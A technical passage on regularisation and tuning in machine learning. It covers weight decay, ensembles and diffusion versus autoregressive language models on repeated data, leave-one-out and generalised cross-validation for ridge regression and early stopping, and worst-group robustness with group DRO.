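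A large ensemble works best when its members train with less weight decay and more passes over the data than would be best for a single model. These settings make each member overfit more, but averaging cancels part of the variance, as it does for the averaged ridgeless fits in an earlier section. Kim and colleagues also suggest that separately trained models learn different useful features of the text. The models have to train independently for this to work. In early experiments, training ten models jointly as one network improved on a single model by only 0.02.

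An ensemble is slow to run, because every member has to process every input. To reduce the compute needed, Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models to generate new text, then trained a single new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original training text. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained on the original text alone.

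Ensembles have also done well in NanoGPT Slowrun, an open competition that gives every entrant the same 100 million tokens of web text, sets no limit on computing and ranks entries by their loss on new text. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, matched the performance that a standard model would normally need 1 billion tokens to reach. The ensemble had 180 parameters for every training token. The comparison with a standard baseline does not separate the effect of ensembling from that of better settings for each model.

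### Diffusion language models on repeated text

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the tokens before it. A diffusion language model instead learns to fill in randomly masked tokens using the text on both sides. In 2025 two groups reported that diffusion models did better than autoregressive ones when both kinds trained repeatedly on a small amount of text. Both groups used a weight decay of λ = 0.1.

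Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens with weak and strong decay:

| Model and decay | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, λ = 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Autoregressive, λ = 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, strong decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |
| Autoregressive, strong decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |

With weak decay, the diffusion model was ahead by 0.28 at 257 million parameters. With strong decay, the autoregressive model was slightly ahead at every size. A diffusion model's loss is only an upper bound on its true loss, so the small differences in the last two rows do not show which type is better. But most of the reported advantage of diffusion models on repeated text came from regularising the autoregressive models too little.

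Decay accounts for only part of the fall from 3.88 to 3.42. Xu and colleagues tuned only the number of passes for the weakly regularised model, which used a learning rate of 0.0002, but tuned λ, the learning rate and the number of passes together for the strongly regularised one. The diffusion rows isolate decay better, because only λ changed. That change lowered the loss by 0.12 at 257 million parameters and by 0.29 at 664 million.

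Random masking seems to be what made diffusion models resistant to overfitting. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy on six benchmarks. An ordinary autoregressive model reached 46.8% and a diffusion model 48.1%. Randomly masking the autoregressive model's inputs raised its accuracy to 48.0%, nearly matching the diffusion model. Raising the weight decay coefficient λ from 0.1 to 0.5 in the ordinary model gave 50.0%. Dropout, which sets a random tenth of the values inside certain layers to zero at each step, gave 51.3%.

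Masking can still help once decay is strong. Xu and colleagues gave autoregressive models the extra training task of predicting the next token from a partly masked copy of the text. This lowered the loss at every model size they tried, by about 0.006 at 72 million parameters and 0.03 at 1.4 billion. They estimate that the gain is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. In linear regression, random noise in the inputs acts as a ridge penalty, so it would add little once λ is tuned. The gain here suggests that masking does something in these models that decay doesn't, though the gain is small compared with that from tuning.

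### How far the linear theory carries over

Kim and colleagues say the steady improvement they found with size agrees with the theory of tuned ridge regression, where a larger model never does worse under suitable assumptions. Their experiments show the main pattern, including the need for a different λ at each size, but cover only a handful of sizes. Weak decay also does not always produce a reversal. In the table above, the autoregressive models with λ = 0.1 also improved with size.

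Language models match ridge regression most closely in how the best decay coefficient changes with the amount of data. In ridge regression on isotropic data, the best coefficient falls as 1/n, where n is the number of samples. In most rows of Xu and colleagues' search on repeated text, it fell by the same factor, to within the spacing of their grid. In one-pass training, under Bergsma's law, it falls only about as D^(−0.47), where D is the amount of data, which fits the view that decay serves a different purpose there.

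The effect of model size is harder to compare with ridge regression, where the best λ and the error both rise with d if the added features are useless, and both fall if every added feature is informative. In language models trained on repeated text, the best λ rises with size while the loss falls. The same pattern can occur in random-feature regression. When all the random features have the same variance, XXᵀ grows in proportion to their number, so the penalty must also grow to have the same effect, while the tuned error still falls. This is only an analogy, because AdamW's shrinkage depends on ηλ, which did not rise steadily with model size.

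Language models match the theory of early stopping in one respect. A stronger penalty makes longer training worthwhile in linear regression, and also in Kim's tuned runs and Lovelace's fitted law. The error due to noise in linear regression also grows at first as the square of the training time. In the flexible form of Lovelace's law, the harm from repetition grows as the 1.7th power of the number of extra passes with λ = 0.1, though the exponent was only about 1.0 on Muennighoff's runs.

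Model size and data also interact as the linear theory suggests. In Hoffmann's law, more text benefits a small model as much as a large one, but Xu and colleagues found that the benefit grows with model size. They proposed a law in which model size or data, whichever is scarcer, limits performance. Fitted to the losses at 100, 200 and 300 million tokens, it predicted the losses at 400 million tokens with a typical error of 0.006, against 0.031 for Hoffmann's law. Similarly, in Simon and colleagues' theory, a random-feature model can learn no more components than the smaller of its number of examples and its number of features.

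Two results for language models do not match linear regression, where the error under a weak penalty falls again once the model is well past the interpolation threshold. Kim's models had up to seven parameters per token, and their loss with λ = 0.1 was still rising at the largest size. Lovelace's overfitting term grows with N without limit, and Lovelace notes that the law does not describe double descent. But nobody has shown that a language model's interpolation threshold lies at one parameter per token, so these models may not have reached it.

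The success of ensembles departs more clearly from ridge theory. In random-feature ridge regression, random weights matter less as the width grows, and infinitely wide models trained on the same data all make the same predictions, so averaging them would change nothing. For language models, Kim and colleagues estimate a loss of 3.43 for one model of unlimited size and 3.17 for an ensemble of many such models, so even very large networks still seem to differ between training runs in ways that make averaging useful.

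## How the penalty and the stopping time are chosen

The formula for λ* depends on σ² and ‖β‖², which are unknown in practice. The best stopping time and weight decay depend on the same unknowns, so people estimate the test error at several settings and keep the one with the lowest estimate.

### Cross-validation for ridge regression

In k-fold cross-validation, we split the data into k equal parts, use each part in turn as the validation set, and average the k errors for each λ. Five and ten are common choices of k.

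The k-fold average estimates the test error of a model trained on n(1 − 1/k) examples, not n. Patil, Wu and Tibshirani note in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* (2024) that the resulting bias can be large when n and d are of similar size. In the example with 500 isotropic features, the unpenalised fit to 625 examples has an excess risk of 1.0. Five-fold cross-validation trains on 500 examples at a time, exactly the interpolation threshold, so its estimate has no finite limit. At λ = 125 the bias is mild, with an estimate of 0.39 and a true value of 0.31. The bias does not affect the choice of λ here, because the best λ is the same for 500 examples as for 625.

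Leave-one-out cross-validation sets k = n, which nearly removes the bias but seems to need n fits for every λ. For ridge regression one fit is enough. The fitted value for example i is a weighted sum of the training labels, and we can write h for the weight on the example's own label (the i-th diagonal entry of X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ). Leave example i out, refit, and let p be the new model's prediction for it. Now put the example back with the label p in place of y. The new model already fits this example exactly, so adding it does not change the solution. The fits with labels y and p therefore come from the same formula with one label changed, and they differ at example i by h(y − p). This gives

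y − p = (y − fitted value)/(1 − h).

Dividing each training error by 1 − h gives the error the model would have made without that example.

We can test the shortcut on the five points from the start. Their labels are −1.5, −1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5 at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and we fit a slope without an intercept, so h = x²/(10 + λ). At λ = 0 the slope is 1. The point at x = −2 has a training error of 0.5 and h = 0.4, so the shortcut gives an error of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 when that point is left out. Refitting to the other four points gives a slope of 7/6 and a prediction of −2.33, which misses the label by the same 0.83.

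### Generalised cross-validation

Generalised cross-validation, which Golub and co-authors proposed for ridge regression in 1979, replaces each h by the average of all n of them. That average is the effective number of parameters divided by n, so

GCV = (mean squared training error) / (1 − effective number/n)².

For the slope, the effective number is 10/(10 + λ). The three error measures are:

| λ | Training error | Leave-one-out | GCV |
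|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.451 | 0.391 |
| 0.25 | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.388 |
| 0.5 | 0.255 | 0.444 | 0.388 |
| 2 | 0.306 | 0.507 | 0.440 |

Training error is always lowest at λ = 0. Leave-one-out error is lowest at λ ≈ 0.42 and GCV at λ ≈ 0.32, while the penalty that is best on average over the noise is λ = 0.25. Five data points are too few to estimate the best penalty more precisely, and the leave-one-out and GCV curves are both nearly flat around their minima.

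The correction matters much more in large models. With 500 features, 500 examples and λ = 125, the effective number of parameters is about 305 and the mean squared training error is only about 0.10. Dividing this error by (1 − 305/500)² gives 0.64, which matches the true test error.

When d exceeds n and λ is zero, every training error is zero and every h is one, so the shortcut gives 0/0. Hastie and colleagues rewrite it to avoid this. In their version, the leave-one-out error for example i is entry i of (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y divided by the i-th diagonal entry of (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹. For a training set of two examples, (1, 0, 1) with label 1 and (0, 1, 1) with label 2, the ridgeless fit reproduces both labels, and the formula gives leave-one-out errors of 0 and 1.5. The formula also works for negative λ, as long as all eigenvalues of XXᵀ + λI stay positive, so a search over λ can include negative values.

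Hastie and colleagues prove that, for isotropic features and a random signal, the λ with the lowest leave-one-out error gives the same risk as the best λ in the limit of large n and d, and so does the λ with the lowest GCV. This is because the leave-one-out error converges to the test error at every λ in any fixed range of positive penalties (in the 1/n convention). They expected the result to carry over to early-stopped gradient descent but did not pursue it.

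### Where the shortcut fails

Patil, Wu and Tibshirani studied whether GCV and leave-one-out cross-validation can choose when to stop gradient descent, and found that GCV fails but leave-one-out works. Gradient descent's fitted values are also weighted sums of the labels, so one can compute GCV at every step. They prove that GCV's estimate of the test error converges to the wrong value at almost every stopping time, even for a true linear model with isotropic Gaussian features. Leave-one-out, with an actual refit for each example, tracks the test error along the whole path, and the step it selects is as good in the limit as the best step. That result doesn't require the true relationship to be linear, but it covers only a bounded training time, so it doesn't apply to the fully converged fit.

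The two-example dataset, where XXᵀ has eigenvalues 3 and 1, shows the failure in a finite sample. Gradient flow trained to the end reaches the same fit as ridge with λ near zero, so the leave-one-out errors are again 0 and 1.5, with a mean square of 1.125. GCV gives 1.125 along the ridge path as λ goes to zero. Along the gradient-flow path it gives 1 as training time grows, because it estimates the leave-one-out errors as −1 and +1.

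GCV gives two different estimates for the same fit because it depends on how the training error approaches zero. Under ridge, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to λ in every direction, so all directions keep contributing to the ratio. Under gradient flow, it shrinks as e⁻ᵗˢ, and late in training only the slowest direction is left. GCV then tends to n times the squared component of the labels along that direction. In one of the paper's simulations, with 3,000 examples, 6,000 features, a signal of length 5 and noise variance 1, the true test error of the fully trained fit is about 14.5, whereas this limit would be in the thousands.

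The proof of the leave-one-out shortcut also fails for early stopping. It relied on the fact that putting the example back with the label p leaves the fitted weights unchanged. Gradient descent passes through many other predictions before it reaches p, and at each earlier step the restored example has a non-zero error that changes the weights. Early stopping is also a ridge problem whose penalty along each direction depends on s, so removing an example changes the penalty. Patil, Wu and Tibshirani repair the argument by replacing the label at every step with the prediction current at that step. Their exact formula takes on the order of n³ + n²k + nk² operations for k steps when d is close to n, compared with n³k for refitting. With 3,000 examples and 1,000 steps, that is roughly 700 times fewer operations, but the formula needs a full decomposition of X, which is impractical for very large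 problems.

### Validation sets and patience

Refitting a neural network n times is usually impractical, so developers hold out a validation set and stop training with a patience rule. Under this rule, they check the validation error at regular intervals, save the weights at each new low, and end training after a fixed number of consecutive checks without a new low. They keep the last saved weights as the final model.

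Holding out data reduces accuracy because it leaves fewer examples for training. In the 500-feature example with 1,000 examples and λ = 125, setting aside 200 raises the excess risk from 0.175 to 0.231. A ridge user can undo this increase by refitting to all 1,000 examples with the chosen λ, since the best λ does not change with n. In the 1/n convention, λ must be rescaled for the refit. Refitting is less straightforward with early stopping, because the best stopping time depends on the singular values, which change with the data.

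A small validation set gives a noisy estimate of a model's error. If prediction errors are normally distributed, the mean squared error on m examples has a relative standard error of √(2/m), or 10% for 200 examples. Comparisons between two similar models on the same examples are more reliable, since their errors tend to be correlated.

Patience rules depend on a rising error curve continuing to rise. In Heckel and Yilmaz's two-feature regression, the excess risk reaches its first low at tn = 0.8 and does not drop below that level until about tn = 17.6. To find the lower second dip, the patience would have to be about 21 times as long as the time taken to reach the first. With a short patience, training would also stop before a network that groks had generalised.

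Training for a fixed number of passes and keeping the best copy of the weights avoids this but takes more computing. Xu and colleagues did so for their weakly regularised diffusion language models, checking validation loss after every pass over 100 million tokens. The best copy came from pass 789 of 800 for the 140-million-parameter model, pass 483 of 500 for the 257-million model, and pass 141 of 500 for the 664-million model. They scored the autoregressive models on their final weights, which gave the diffusion models a slight advantage and makes the autoregressive models' lead under strong decay a little more convincing.

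Loss early in training can be a poor guide to the best penalty as well as the best stopping time. Kim and colleagues compared a run with λ = 1.6 to the best run with λ = 0.1. The run with λ = 1.6 had the higher loss for most of training and fell below the other only near the end, so anyone who cancelled runs that looked poor halfway through would have discarded the better setting. The first half of a 16-pass run also cannot be used in place of an 8-pass run, because each run has its own learning-rate schedule.

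### What a wrong penalty costs

How carefully should one search? The formula of Hastie and colleagues for the risk at any λ gives an answer for the linear example, where the best penalty is 125 for every n:

| Examples n | λ = 12.5 | λ = 125 | λ = 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 500 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 5,000 | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.065 |

At the threshold, n = 500, a penalty ten times too low nearly doubles the excess risk, which is worse than the effect of one ten times too high. Elsewhere, too high a penalty does more harm. With 5,000 examples, a penalty ten times too low raises the excess risk by about 2%, while one ten times too high multiplies it by 2.4. It is therefore safer to err low when data are plentiful and high when n is close to d.

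Choosing a λ that is off by a factor of two matters little even at the threshold, where λ = 62.5 and λ = 250 both give 0.42. For ridge regression, a search that doubles λ at each step is therefore closely spaced enough, but one that multiplies it by ten is risky near the threshold and acceptable only far from it.

### Tuning several settings at once

From here on, λ is the optimiser's weight-decay coefficient. When training a network, AdamW shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate, so the right λ depends on η. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* describes a common shortcut of holding ηλ constant.

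But the same 2025 paper found that raising λ at a fixed learning rate speeds up short training runs. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best λ rises with the number of passes over the training data, up to 1.6 for a model with only 30 million parameters.

Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate η, the number of passes and the weight decay λ together, changing one setting at a time. Each round of their search trains the six neighbours of the best run so far, which move one of the three settings up or down by one notch. A full grid of four learning rates, seven pass counts and eight decay values would take 224 runs for one model size. Their search takes seven runs to confirm that a setting is better than its neighbours, plus the runs needed to reach it. It can get stuck where only changing two settings at once would help, which could well happen when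 the product ηλ matters, but they saw no such case in their early experiments. They also found that the losses of runs differing only in random seed had a standard deviation of about 0.008, so one run per setting is not enough to rank settings whose losses are closer than that.

Tuning a small model and copying its settings to a large one would take much less compute than tuning the large one. Kim and colleagues tried this with their 150-million-parameter model. When they copied its λ, models no longer improved steadily with size, as the previous section described. When they copied its 16 passes, the gains levelled off much sooner.

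Xu and colleagues found that the best settings depend on model size. On 100 million tokens, a model with 72 million parameters did best with 32 passes, λ = 0.4 and η = 0.01, while one with 1.4 billion parameters did best with 16 passes, λ = 3.2 and η = 0.001. Using λ = 0.4 on the large model with η = 0.001 would make the shrinkage per step eight times weaker than at its best settings. The product ηλ carries over better, at 0.004 for the small model and 0.0032 for the large one, but it dips to 0.0016 at sizes in between. Sixteen passes was also the most they tried for the largest model, so its true best may be higher, and a wider search would be needed to check.

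### Which test error?

The best penalty can depend on the target used to choose it. Along a single direction, the best ridge penalty is σ²/c². With σ² = 1, the best λ is 4 if the test inputs vary only along a direction with c = 0.5, and 0.25 if they vary only along one with c = 2. Patil, Du and Tibshirani showed that a change in the test data can even make the best penalty negative. Han and colleagues found that, in language models, the λ with the lowest pretraining loss was often too small for the best results after fine-tuning.

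The conflict can be severe when one group of examples is rare. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained image classifiers on two such datasets. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show one on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training faces are blond men. They compared ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, with group DRO, which minimises the loss of the group whose loss is currently highest. The strong penalty was 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, compared with a standard 0.0001. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

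| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, standard penalty | 97.3 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| Average loss, strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 95.8 | 37.8 |
| Average loss, early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 94.6 | 25.0 |
| Group DRO, standard penalty | 97.4 | 76.9 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6 | 84.6 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
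| Group DRO, early stopping | 93.2 | 86.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |

With the standard penalty, the networks fitted essentially every training example under either objective. Group DRO then had almost no training error left to reduce, which explains why it made no difference on CelebA. A strong penalty or early stopping prevents a perfect fit, so training accuracy has to fall somewhere. Under the average loss, it falls on the rare group. Group DRO keeps that group's training accuracy high, and the regularisation preserves most of that accuracy on new examples.

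On CelebA with ordinary training, the strong penalty raised average accuracy by a percentage point and lowered worst-group accuracy by more than three. Someone tuning for average accuracy would have chosen it. Under group DRO, they would have chosen the standard penalty, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, less than half that of the strong penalty. For a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, a stronger weight penalty did not help, but early stopping with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%.

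Some later penalties behave differently. *Elastic Representation* (2025) penalises the network's internal representations instead of its weights. On CelebA, accuracy on the blond minority groups rose steadily with the strength of that penalty and eventually exceeded the average accuracy.

Tuning for a rare group requires knowing which validation examples belong to it. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compared many methods, some of which train without group labels, but used group labels to choose the final weights for all of them. The reported accuracies therefore depend on group labels that a user may not have.

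The validation set needs enough examples of the minority group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a case with only two minority examples for validation, where a long search can select a model that got both right by luck. If each model has an even chance on each example, one model in four gets both right, and at least one of 20 independent models will almost certainly do so.

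*ShakyPrepend* (2026) measured this trade-off in simulations where the total loss and the worst group's loss favoured different solutions. Tuning for the worst group lowered that group's loss with 26,000 training points, but with 260 it could result in a higher loss for that group than tuning for the total loss did, because the estimate for a small group was so noisy. The paper recommends tuning for the error that matters when there is enough validation data to measure it, and for the total loss otherwise.
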